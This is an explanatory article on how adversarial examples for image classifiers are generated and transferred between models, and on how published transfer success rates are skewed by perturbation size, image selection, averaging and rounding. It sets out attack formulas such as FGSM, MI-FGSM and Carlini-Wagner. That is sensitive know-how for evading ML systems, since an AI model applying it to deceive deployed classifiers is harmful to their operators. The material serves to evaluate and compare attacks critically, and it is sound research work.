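# Measuring the transferability of adversarial examples: success rates, perturbation size and fair comparison

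## How adversarial examples are made and how they transfer

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The difference between the altered input and the original is called the perturbation. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of one such network, GoogLeNet, with a perturbation about as large as the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

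Some adversarial examples built on one model also fool others, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer when they first described adversarial examples. Networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassified the same altered image, according to Goodfellow and colleagues. Transfer matters for security because it lets attackers target a model they cannot inspect. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers more than one hundred attack algorithms designed for transfer. Researchers usually rank such algorithms by transfer success rate, the share of examples that a new model gets wrong. But attacks differ in how much they change the image, and a larger change tends to fool more models, so a higher success rate may reflect a larger change rather than a better algorithm.

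### Access to the victim model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model (often called a "surrogate"), to which he has full access, and then submits the finished image to the victim model. Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, use "one-shot" for the strict version, in which the attacker gets no feedback from the victim and so cannot correct the image. They had in mind web services, which a company may build on a free, well-known network. An attacker can download the same network or a closely related one.

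In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim model's architecture and parameters and computes the perturbation directly on that model. Other attackers see only the victim's outputs and send it many trial images. Wang and colleagues call these attacks score-based if they use the victim's output scores and decision-based if they use only the predicted label. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) point out in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* that decision-based attacks typically need thousands of queries to find a small perturbation.

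The line between transfer attacks and query-based attacks is slightly blurred. Maho and colleagues also count as transfer a procedure that isn't one-shot, in which the attacker computes only the perturbation's direction on the source model, then uses a few queries to the victim to find how far to go in that direction.

### The size of a perturbation

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels with three colour values each, so 150,528 numbers, normally on a scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation δ is a list of 150,528 differences. To speak of its size one has to boil the list down to a single number, and the usual ways of doing so are these:

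$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{RMSE} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change made to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the list of changes. RMSE, the root-mean-square error, divides that length by the square root of the number of values N, which makes images of different sizes comparable. Changing every value by 1 gives an L2 norm of 388 on a 224 by 224 image and 518 on a 299 by 299 image, but an RMSE of 1 on both.

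The measures can disagree wildly. Here are four perturbations of the 224 by 224 image:

| Perturbation | L∞ | L2 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value changed by 16 | 16 | 16 | 0.04 |
| All 150,528 values changed by 16 | 16 | 6,208 | 16 |
| All 150,528 values changed by 1 | 1 | 388 | 1 |
| The three values of one pixel changed by 224 | 224 | 388 | 1 |

The single altered value and the wholly altered image have the same L∞ norm, although their RMSE differs by a factor of 388. In the last two rows, L2 and RMSE are identical, but the largest change differs by a factor of 224. RMSE can never exceed the L∞ norm, so a limit on the largest change also caps the total change, though the total can be far below that cap.

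Papers also use different pixel scales. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report distances for pixel values between 0 and 1, so a change of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale becomes 16/255, or about 0.063.

### Attacks within a fixed limit

The first large group of attacks takes a limit ε on the perturbation as given and tries to do as much damage as possible inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the problem as

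$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where x is the image, y its correct class, θ the model's parameters and S the set of allowed perturbations, usually all those with an L∞ norm of at most ε. L is the loss (other papers write J), the number that training pushes down; it is high when the model gives little probability to the correct class. The attacker pushes it up instead, and changes the image rather than the parameters.

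The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The gradient ∇J shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. FGSM changes every value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, regardless of how strongly that value affects the loss.

A linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, is the easiest place to see why this works. If the attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn. With 150,528 values, shifting each by a single step raises the sum by 150,528 times m. Random noise of the same maximum size has an expected effect of zero because its contributions cancel. The damage therefore depends on the direction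 of the shift and, for a fixed direction, grows in proportion to ε. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are linear enough for the same thing to happen. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software collection of attacks, notes that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the perturbation easier for a person to notice.

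The iterated version, I-FGSM, takes T smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

Clip moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which called the method the "basic iterative method", used steps of size 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and set the number of steps by a rule that gives 20 at ε = 16. Other researchers set α = ε/T, so the image cannot leave the permitted region and clipping to ε is unnecessary.

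Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, with the clipping step written as a projection onto the allowed set. It commonly starts at a random point inside the limit rather than at the original image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it many times on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images. The runs ended with very similar losses but quite different perturbations, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. Many perturbations therefore do about equally well on the source model, and an attacker can't tell from that model's loss alone which of them would also make a victim model misclassify the image.

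Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, thought that I-FGSM chose badly among them. In their account it moves greedily at every step, ends up in a poor local maximum and overfits the source model, much as a student might memorise the answers to one exam paper. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

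Here g starts at zero, α is ε/T, and the decay factor μ sets how much of the previous g carries over into each step. With μ = 0, the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, puts gradients from different steps on a common scale. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that g therefore accumulates the directions of the gradients rather than their raw values.

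Dong and colleagues generated adversarial examples on Inception v3. FGSM fooled that model on 72.3% of images, and I-FGSM and MI-FGSM fooled it on 100%. Against Inception v4, the rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM. FGSM was the weakest attack on the source model but transferred better than I-FGSM, which iterates without momentum. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found the same order when transferring from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, with rates of 54.6% for FGSM, 36.5% for I-FGSM and 57.9% for MI-FGSM, although MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM was much smaller.

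Overfitting is a reasonable explanation for I-FGSM's poor transferability, but a smaller total perturbation could also explain it. FGSM changes almost every input value by the full ε. In I-FGSM, a value whose gradient changes sign between steps moves back and forth and can end well short of that limit. Success rates alone don't show how much of FGSM's advantage comes from a better direction and how much from a larger total change.

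### Other ways to improve transfer

Most later attacks for transfer keep the small signed steps and the limit, and change what goes into the gradient. DI (for "diverse inputs") randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size before each gradient computation, and is the best-known of the input-transformation attacks. Wang and colleagues sort the rest into five further families:

- Gradient-based attacks, MI-FGSM among them, change how the attacker computes gradients or combines them from step to step.
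- Attacks with an advanced objective replace the usual loss, for instance with the distance between the source model's internal features for the original and for the altered image.
- Model-related attacks modify the forward or backward computation inside the source model to suit its architecture.
- Ensemble attacks use several source models at once; Dong and colleagues average the models' logits, the raw class scores before their conversion into probabilities, and attack the average.
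- Generation-based attacks train a separate network that produces the perturbation directly.

For their comparison, Wang and colleagues resized the images to 224 by 224 and limited the L∞ norm of the perturbation to 16/255, which they describe as common practice. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, ran for ten steps of 1.6/255, and targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong answer, ran for 300 steps. All the attacks had the same limit, but it only restricts the largest change to any pixel value. The table above shows how much the overall size of the perturbation can still vary.

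### Attacks that look for the smallest change

The other group of attacks turns the problem around. The wrong answer is now the requirement, and the size of the perturbation is what the algorithm tries to reduce. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, state it as

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x+r) \neq \hat{k}(x)$$

where k̂(x) is the class that the model assigns. For a linear model with two classes the answer is simple geometry. The boundary between the classes is a flat surface, and the smallest perturbation runs straight to its nearest point. DeepFool treats a neural network as if it were linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats this until the label changes. Since the procedure can stop exactly on the boundary, the algorithm lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to get across. There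 is no guarantee that the result is the true minimum, though its inventors believe that it comes close.

DeepFool stops as soon as the source model's prediction changes, so its examples lie just past that model's decision boundary. This makes them poorly suited to transfer, because a victim model whose boundary lies slightly further out in the same direction will still classify them correctly.

Carlini and Wagner's attack is adjustable in this respect. It is targeted, with t as the class that the attacker wants, and it minimises a weighted sum:

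$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The image must also stay within the valid range of pixel values. The L2 version of the attack uses the squared norm. Z(x')ᵢ is the logit of class i, and the term f falls as the logit of class t approaches the highest logit among the other classes. A search finds the smallest weight c for which the attack succeeds. When the confidence setting κ is 0, f stops falling once these two logits are equal. With a higher κ, f keeps falling until the logit of t is higher by κ, which requires a larger perturbation and moves the image further into the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner used such high-confidence examples to transfer attacks from an ordinary network to one trained to resist them.

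In a transfer comparison, "the Carlini and Wagner attack" can refer to quite different attacks. Petrov and Hospedales ran it with κ = 50. They describe Z as the softmax probabilities, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1, so κ = 50 only makes sense if Z is the logits, as in the original definition.

Rounding can also erase very small perturbations, because common image formats store pixel values as whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding slightly degrades their examples, and they repair the damage with a further search when necessary. Petrov and Hospedales warn that rounding can restore the correct answer even on the source model.

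### Success rate or size

The groups differ in what the attacker holds fixed, not in the choice of norm. FGSM has a version with an L2 limit, and Carlini and Wagner built a smallest-change attack for L∞. What the attacker holds fixed also determines the natural measure of a good attack. For the white-box case, Maho and colleagues say that one judges an attack with a set budget, such as PGD, by its success rate, and DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack by the size of the perturbation, because the latter two almost always succeed on the model under attack.

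That rule works within either group, but it doesn't work for transfer. Even an attack that always succeeds on the source model may fail on the victim, so researchers report a success rate for both groups. PGD works within a perturbation limit chosen in advance, whereas DeepFool tries to change the image as little as possible, and Dong and colleagues point out that methods like DeepFool aren't guaranteed to stay under any particular limit. Petrov and Hospedales observe that an attack may transfer better simply because it changes the image more. If PGD fools more victim models than DeepFool, we therefore can't tell from the success rates alone whether it found better directions or only moved further.

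## What a transfer success rate counts

Wang and colleagues, who call it the attack success rate, write the transfer success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(A) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A} \mathbb{1}\left(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right)$$

where A is the set of adversarial examples, f the victim model and yᵢ the correct class of image i. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the victim's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so a victim that mislabels 546 of 1,000 altered images gives a rate of 54.6%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, use the same formula to compare 23 attacks.

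The formula leaves open which images belong in A and whether the victim had to classify the originals correctly. An image counts even if it failed to fool the source model. The formula also covers only one victim, whereas benchmarks tend to rank attacks by an average over many.

### Errors that the attack did not cause

Wang and colleagues define an attack as one where the model classifies the original image correctly and the altered one incorrectly. But their success rate counts every altered image that the victim misclassifies, even if the victim would also have misclassified the original.

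The effect is easy to write down. Let c be the victim's clean error, the share of unaltered images it gets wrong. Let t be the share of the other images on which the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, and s the share of clean errors that remain errors after the attack. The reported rate r is then

$$r = c\,s + (1-c)\,t$$

An untargeted attack pushes the image away from its correct class, so s should be close to 1. Even a worthless attack, with t = 0, therefore has a success rate of about c, which makes the clean error roughly the minimum success rate.

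The benchmark by Wang and colleagues probably contains such a floor. One of the victim networks is adversarially trained, meaning that its training included adversarial examples. FGSM scores 40.0% on it, I-FGSM 39.7% and MI-FGSM 40.6%. The best gradient-based attack in the same table, GRA, which averages gradients from points around the current image, reaches 49.7%. On VGG-16, an ordinary network, the gradient-based attacks range from 36.5% to 95.3%.

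Reading the 40% as clean error is an inference, because the benchmark's tables have no row for unaltered images, but it has some support. Zhao and colleagues note that adversarial training reduces a model's ordinary accuracy. Targeted attacks on the same network score between 0.0% and 0.3%, except for one called OPS, which scores 45.2%. A network that simply mislabelled about two images in five would show similarly low rates, since a clean error will rarely land on the attacker's chosen class. But targeted examples transfer badly in general, so an accurate network that resists attacks well might show them too.

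If the inference is right, the floor hides most of the difference between attacks. Suppose the clean error is 38%, just below the lowest rate that any untargeted attack in the benchmark scores on this network, and all clean errors persist. Then FGSM's 40.0% corresponds to t = 3.2%, and GRA's 49.7% to t = 18.9%. GRA's published rate is only about a quarter higher than FGSM's, but GRA would have overturned almost six times as large a share of the right answers.

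The pattern is similar for a second victim, randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority label. The success rates against it are 26.8% for FGSM, 26.2% for I-FGSM and 27.4% for MI-FGSM.

### Which images enter the count

The obvious remedy is to choose images so that clean errors can't occur, but studies do this differently. Most use images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, usually with 1,000 classes. In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) check only the source model's answer to the clean image, while Petrov and Hospedales also require high confidence from every model in their experiment.

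| Study | Images | Condition on the clean image | Victims whose clean errors can still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 from an ImageNet-compatible set | None in the formula | All |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 drawn at random, minus exclusions | Source model is right | All nine |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5,000, about five per class | Four main models are right | The vision transformer and the defended models |
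| Petrov and Hospedales | 496 from five classes | All five models are right with at least 0.98 confidence | None |

An invented example shows how much such rules can change the success rate for the same attack. Of 1,000 original images, the source model misclassifies 200 and the victim also misclassifies 200, with 150 in common, so both models classify 750 correctly. After the attack, the victim still misclassifies its original 200. It also misclassifies 300 of the 750 images that both models had right, and 25 of the 50 that only the victim had right. Among the 750, the attack fools the source model on 500 images, which include 280 of the victim's 300 new errors.

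| Images counted | Victim's errors | Number of images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 525 | 1,000 | 52.5% |
| Source right on the original | 350 | 800 | 43.8% |
| Both right on the original | 300 | 750 | 40.0% |
| Both right, and the attack fooled the source | 280 | 500 | 56.0% |

Chen and colleagues use the rule in the second row. Images that the source model gets wrong are often hard for other models too, so skipping them removes many of the victim's clean errors and lowers the rate. The rate still counts errors that only the victim makes, which are probably most common in the three of the study's nine victims that are adversarially trained. The excluded images also depend on the source model, so the rates for the study's four source models come from slightly different sets of images.

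Zhao and colleagues' rule is close to the third row but stricter, because four models must all classify the image correctly. It brings the floor to zero for Inception v3, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but not for the vision transformer (a network that processes the image as a sequence of patches) or the nine defences, some of which alter the image before classifying it and may cause errors of their own. The rule probably also favours easy images, since four different networks have to classify them correctly. Making a victim fail on these images should therefore be harder than on images that only the victim has to classify correctly.

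Petrov and Hospedales deliberately go furthest in this direction. They wanted images far from the decision boundaries, so that random changes would rarely succeed. Confidence is only a rough guide to that distance, but the selection should still lower the success rate, most of all for small perturbations. It also means that the attack almost certainly caused any wrong answer that follows it, and that the transfer success rate is 100% minus the victim's accuracy, which they measured. However, their rates describe easy images from five classes, so an attacker who wants to alter an arbitrary photograph would probably do better than those rates suggest.

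So a success rate of 40% under one of these rules is a different result from 40% under another. Comparing two attacks within a study is safer if both are tested on the same images, although a floor on the success rate still narrows the gap between them.

The number of images also limits how precisely a success rate can be measured. On the adversarially trained network, the rates for I-FGSM, FGSM and MI-FGSM amount to 397, 400 and 406 errors per 1,000 images. A rate of 40% on 1,000 randomly drawn images has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Attacks tested on the same images can be compared somewhat more precisely, but a gap of three images still means very little. Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images. Sixteen of their 23 attacks involve no randomness and gave identical results each time, and the standard deviation for the other seven was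 at most 1.3 points. These repeats measure only the variation caused by randomness in the attacks, and drawing different images would add more. Zhao and colleagues also report that none of the papers that introduced these attacks included any statistical analysis.

### Images that fail on the source model

Strictly speaking, an adversarial example can transfer only if it fooled the source model, but the usual success rate doesn't require this. When Wang and colleagues ran FGSM on ResNet-50, only 49.2% of the 1,000 resulting images fooled ResNet-50 itself, which still classified the rest correctly. VGG-16 misclassified 54.6% of the same images. At least 54 images therefore failed on the source model but count as successes on VGG-16, though VGG-16 may have misclassified some of them even without the perturbation.

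Zhao and colleagues consider success on the source model irrelevant to transferability. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often an attacker succeeds with the images he set out to alter. But an attacker who gets only one attempt at the victim model can test each image on his source model first and hold back the failures. He cares about the success rate among the images he submits. In the last row of the invented example, holding back the failures raises the rate from 40% to 56%.

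The distinction barely matters for I-FGSM, which fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images. It could matter a lot for FGSM, because about half the images would drop out of the denominator. How much the rate would rise depends on how many of the victim's errors are among the remaining images, which can't be worked out from the two totals.

Another approach is to make every attack succeed on the source model. Petrov and Hospedales chose settings strong enough to bring the source model's accuracy close to zero; the highest remaining accuracy was 2.0%, for I-FGSM on VGG-19. However, they measured this before trimming the perturbations to various limits and rounding the pixel values, so a finished image may no longer fool its source model. Chen and colleagues instead ran every attack until the source model's loss reached the same fixed value. This makes the attacks about equally strong on the source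 model, though their effects on the victim models may differ.

### Any wrong answer, or one in particular

A targeted attack succeeds when f(x) = t, where t is the class the attacker chose, rather than whenever f(x) ≠ y. Zhao and colleagues explain that this is much harder because it requires a specific direction, while many directions, including random ones, can lead to some wrong answer. MI-FGSM's targeted success rate stayed below 3% in all their tests.

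Two attacks can change places depending on which condition applies. DeCoWA warps the image before each gradient computation, and L2T learns which combinations of transformations to use. Wang and colleagues tried both on ResNet-50 and transferred the results to VGG-16. In the untargeted test, DeCoWA scored 98.7% and L2T 95.1%. In the targeted test DeCoWA fell to 20.7%, L2T only to 80.5%. (The targeted test allowed more steps, but equally many for both attacks.)

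The type of attack and the way of scoring it are separate choices. Zhao and colleagues include a targeted attack, TTP, in their untargeted comparison and count any wrong prediction as a success. A low score for a targeted attack may therefore mean that the victim model's predictions were usually correct, or that they were usually wrong but didn't match the attacker's target.

Even among untargeted attacks, equal success rates can reflect rather different errors. Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM and similar attacks spread errors fairly evenly over the classes, but with CDA, a generation-based attack, the model labelled almost every image "harp". All these errors count equally toward the success rate, as would a confusion between two breeds of dog. A defender might well notice the repeated "harp" label more easily than errors spread over many classes.

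### Averages over victims

To rank dozens of attacks, researchers usually average each attack's separate success rates. Wang and colleagues average over 13 models, of which eight are ordinary networks and five are defences. Four of the ordinary networks are convolutional (the older design, which slides small filters across the image) and four are vision transformers. One of the convolutional networks, ResNet-50, is also the source model, so its success rate doesn't measure transfer.

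When the average includes the source model, ResNet-50, FGSM scores 30.3%, I-FGSM 27.7% and MI-FGSM 38.3%. I-FGSM almost always fools ResNet-50, so that column accounts for 7.7 points of I-FGSM's average, compared with 3.8 points of FGSM's. Averaged over only the 12 victim models, the scores are 28.7%, 21.7% and 33.1%. FGSM's lead over I-FGSM grows from 2.6 to 7.0 points, while MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM shrinks from 8.0 to 4.5.

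Those three attacks keep their order when the source column is removed, but others don't. I-FGS²M and VA-I-FGSM, two variants of I-FGSM, have published averages of 31.4% and 32.3%, slightly above FGSM. Without the source column, they drop to 25.7% and 26.7%, below FGSM. Two targeted attacks, SU and IDAA, also switch places. SU has the higher published average, 10.8% to IDAA's 8.7%, because it fools ResNet-50, the source model, every time, while IDAA does so only 34.3% of the time. On the 12 victims alone, IDAA averages 6.6% and SU 3.4%.

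Ensemble attacks get an even larger boost, because four of the 13 columns are source models. The baseline, a plain ensemble attack, averages 66.8% across all 13 but 52.2% on the nine models it was not built on.

Leaving out the source doesn't settle which victims the average should include. The same rates, grouped by type of victim, give quite different pictures:

| Average over | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
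|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 30.3% | 27.7% | 38.3% |
| 12 victims, without the source | 28.7% | 21.7% | 33.1% |
| 3 convolutional victims | 45.2% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| 4 vision transformers | 16.0% | 12.3% | 22.8% |
| 5 defences | 28.9% | 24.6% | 31.5% |

FGSM leads I-FGSM by 15.9 points on the convolutional victims, which resemble the source most closely, but by only 3.7 points on the transformers. A benchmark with more transformers would give lower scores for all three attacks and a smaller gap between FGSM and I-FGSM. The average for the defences includes the two suspected floors, at about 40% and 26%, which raise every attack's average by nearly the same amount. It also includes DiffPure, which tries to remove the perturbation with an image-generating model, and against which FGSM beats MI-FGSM by 15.8% to 13.3%.

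## Attacks whose perturbations differ by orders of magnitude

Whichever images and victims are averaged over, two attacks are comparable only if they change the images by similar amounts, and they often don't. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, point out that even a single smallest-change attack makes perturbations of different sizes on different images. This is because some images lie closer to a decision boundary than others.

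Attacks with a fixed perturbation limit can change an image far more than attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Carlini and Wagner measured untargeted attacks on Inception v3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The average L2 norm of the perturbation was 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own attack. For images of 299 by 299 pixels, these norms correspond to RMSEs of 0.45 and 0.16 on the 0 to 255 scale. On that scale, FGSM with a limit of 16 changes almost every value by 16, so its RMSE is close to 16, about 36 times DeepFool's and 100 times that of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

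You can't always tell from an attack's name which group it belongs to. The version of FGSM in the software library Foolbox (documented in *Gradient-based attacks*) raises ε gradually until the model misclassifies the image, which makes it a smallest-change attack along a fixed direction. Foolbox's PGD also searches for a small ε by default and uses the value the user enters only as a starting point. Two researchers who both report "PGD with ε = 0.3" may therefore have made perturbations of very different sizes.

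### Why shared thresholds fail

Petrov and Hospedales focused their 2019 study on this problem. They first considered the usual approach of choosing several thresholds for perturbation size and comparing the attacks at each. To show why this doesn't work, they ran five Foolbox attacks on one sample image and recorded the normalised mean squared error of the adversarial examples each attack found. The RMSE columns below convert their figures to the 0 to 255 scale, assuming "normalised" means pixel values between 0 and 1.

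| Attack | Squared error, first example | Squared error, last example | RMSE, first | RMSE, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.0000080 | 0.0000119 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Saliency map | 0.000607 | 0.0659 | 6.3 | 65 |
| Iterative gradient | 0.00109 | 0.0972 | 8.4 | 80 |
| Blended noise | 0.0349 | 0.0964 | 48 | 79 |
| Contrast reduction | 0.0948 | 0.0986 | 79 | 80 |

DeepFool produces perturbations with a squared error of about 0.000012, while the smallest error with contrast reduction is 0.095, roughly 8,000 times as much. The RMSE differs by a factor of 89.

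DeepFool and contrast reduction both stop at the first misclassification, but DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary, so the perturbation stays tiny. Contrast reduction doesn't use the model's gradients. According to Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, it lowers the contrast of the image until the model misclassifies it. It can only move the image along one line, towards a uniform grey, and it had to move the sample image very far. Blended noise works similarly but mixes the image with random noise.

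If the RMSE thresholds are 1, 2 and 5, DeepFool has an example for each, but contrast reduction has none, so its success rate is zero throughout. If the thresholds are 80, 90 and 100, contrast reduction has examples to compare, but DeepFool has the same finished image each time, with an RMSE of 0.9. DeepFool's success rate would then be the same at all three thresholds, and we couldn't use it to tell how well its direction would transfer with a larger perturbation.

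The flat line isn't a problem for white-box attacks. Bouniot and colleagues run a smallest-change attack once and count, for each ε, how many of the resulting perturbations are smaller than ε. This works because the attack finds approximately the perturbation size at which the attacked model fails, but it doesn't find that size for a victim model that wasn't used in the attack.

Petrov and Hospedales also considered comparing only similar algorithms, with perturbations in the same range, but thought this too restrictive because new attacks keep appearing. It would also rule out comparing fixed-limit attacks with smallest-change attacks.

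### Rounding to whole pixel values

Very low thresholds have another drawback, because rounding can undo such small perturbations. The original pixel values are whole numbers, so rounding removes any change smaller than 0.5. For example, changes of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 to four values become 0, 0, 0 and 1, which alters the perturbation's direction as well as its size. DeepFool's average RMSE on Inception v3 is 0.45, small enough for rounding to matter, and its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a small change can move them back to the correct side.

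Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 publicly available attack and verification tools with default settings and rechecked each result after converting it to whole pixel values. For most of the ImageNet attacks, they used 100 images from 100 classes and classified the rounded images with the same model they had attacked. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM kept their 100% success rate. L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used when they first made adversarial examples, fell from 100% to 77%, DeepFool to 23%, and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack to 10%.

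The last two figures can't be used to rank the tools, because the tools attacked different networks and Bu and colleagues made every attack targeted that could be, which gave Carlini and Wagner's the harder task. Bu and colleagues themselves warn that comparisons between the tools may be unfair. But the losses are much greater than the slight degradation Carlini and Wagner described for their own attack, whose success rates they report only after rounding and repair. Very small perturbations can also survive when pixel values must be whole numbers. With the L∞ version of their attack, Carlini and Wagner could give an ImageNet image any label they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each value.

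Rounding usually has little effect on fixed-limit attacks because their changes are large or are whole numbers of pixel levels. Bu and colleagues ran FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.3, which is 76.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and rounding reduced its success rate from 98.61% to 98.58%. With ε = 76/255, a whole number of levels, rounding did not reduce the success rate. Carlini and Wagner likewise say that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at ε = 0.1.

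A transfer test that skips rounding pixel values therefore favours smallest-change attacks, because it counts images that an attacker could not save as an ordinary file. It is hard to say how much this inflates their transfer success rates, since examples that barely fool the source model rarely transfer anyway.

### Clipping after the attack

As a remedy, Petrov and Hospedales proposed letting every attack make a large perturbation and trimming it afterwards. They cropped their 496 images to 224 by 224 pixels. The models were VGG16, VGG19, Inception v3, Xception and Inception-ResNet v2, plus two ensembles that average their members' outputs. One ensemble combined the two VGG networks, and the other combined the remaining three models. Each of the seven classifiers served as both a source and a victim.

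They ran three untargeted attacks on each source with deliberately strong settings:

- FGSM with ε = 100
- I-FGSM with 100 steps of size 1 and no clipping between steps, to match FGSM's ε
- the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack with a learning rate of 7, a confidence of 50 and at most 100 iterations

After undoing the rescaling that the networks require, they moved any value below 0 or above 255 back into the valid range. Then they clipped the perturbation to a range r and rounded:

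$$x^{(r)} = \mathrm{round}\left(x + \min\left(\max\left(x^{adv} - x,\; -r\right),\; r\right)\right)$$

A value that the attack has raised by 63 ends up 10 higher at r = 10, and 63 higher at r = 70. They repeated this in steps of 5 from r = 0 to r = 150, and recorded the accuracy of all seven classifiers at every step. Each of the 147 combinations of attack, source and victim gives a curve of accuracy against r. At r = 0 the image is the original, which all the models classify correctly.

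For one source per attack, they show the clipped images and give the success rate averaged over all models. The source is the VGG ensemble for FGSM and VGG19 for the other two attacks.

| Clip range | FGSM | I-FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | I-FGSM's lead over FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% | 48% | −1 |
| 20 | 63% | 70% | 62% | 7 |
| 30 | 71% | 81% | 71% | 10 |
| 40 | 77% | 86% | 77% | 9 |
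| 50 | 83% | 88% | 81% | 5 |
| 60 | 87% | 89% | 85% | 2 |
| 70 | 90% | 89% | 88% | −1 |

The three attacks are about equal at a limit of 10 and again at 70, but I-FGSM leads by ten points at 30, a difference that a test only at 10 would miss. With 496 images, the standard error for one victim is about 2 points, so the differences at either end of the table mean little, but the lead at 30 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of images. Linear interpolation between 10 and 20 gives I-FGSM a lead of about 4 points at the common limit of 16.

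Differences between the attacks' success rates inevitably narrow somewhat at the top, because no rate can exceed 100%, and also at small perturbations, where all three rates must approach zero. The attacks differ most in the middle of the range, but nothing in the method makes that the right place to rank them. Petrov and Hospedales also plotted their results against SSIM, a measure of visible degradation, and found those curves consistent with the first set.

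### Sources and settings behind the curves

These averages, too, include the source model. If they cover all seven classifiers, I-FGSM's 48% at a range of 10 could mean that its source, VGG19, failed on every image and the other six averaged 39%. Those six aren't all independent of the source, since VGG19 is half of the VGG ensemble. The overlap is worse for FGSM, whose source is the VGG ensemble, because three of the seven classifiers are the source itself or one of its two members.

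The two sets of images also had different sources, an ensemble for one and a single network for the other, so part of the ten-point gap may come from the sources rather than the attacks. Petrov and Hospedales made a second comparison that averages over the sources, which is fairer on this point.

The choice of strong settings is a more basic problem. Petrov and Hospedales searched for them by hand, because the attacks ran too slowly for a systematic search, and their only firm criterion was that the source model should misclassify most images. Many settings would meet that criterion, and each could give a different curve after clipping. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, they raised the learning rate 1,400-fold from Foolbox's default of 0.005 and cut the iterations from 1,000 to 100. According to the documentation, too few iterations require a large learning rate and produce poor results. For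 an attack that minimises the perturbation, poor results presumably mean large perturbations, which is what Petrov and Hospedales wanted.

The same attack settings may have had different effects on different source networks. Bu and colleagues note that Keras, the library from which the study took its preprocessing, only subtracts a mean from VGG images, leaving them on a scale with 255 steps, but rescales images for Inception v3 to between −1 and 1. A step of 1 is a single pixel level on the VGG scale and half the range on the Inception scale. If Petrov and Hospedales applied the listed settings directly to the preprocessed images, I-FGSM was a far cruder attack on the Inception networks. This would not affect the table above, because all its sources are VGG networks.

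### What clipping does to each attack

Clipping the perturbation works almost perfectly for FGSM. The attack computes one gradient, at the original image, and the gradient's signs don't depend on ε. Clipping a perturbation of 100 to a range of 10 therefore gives the same image that FGSM would have produced with ε = 10.

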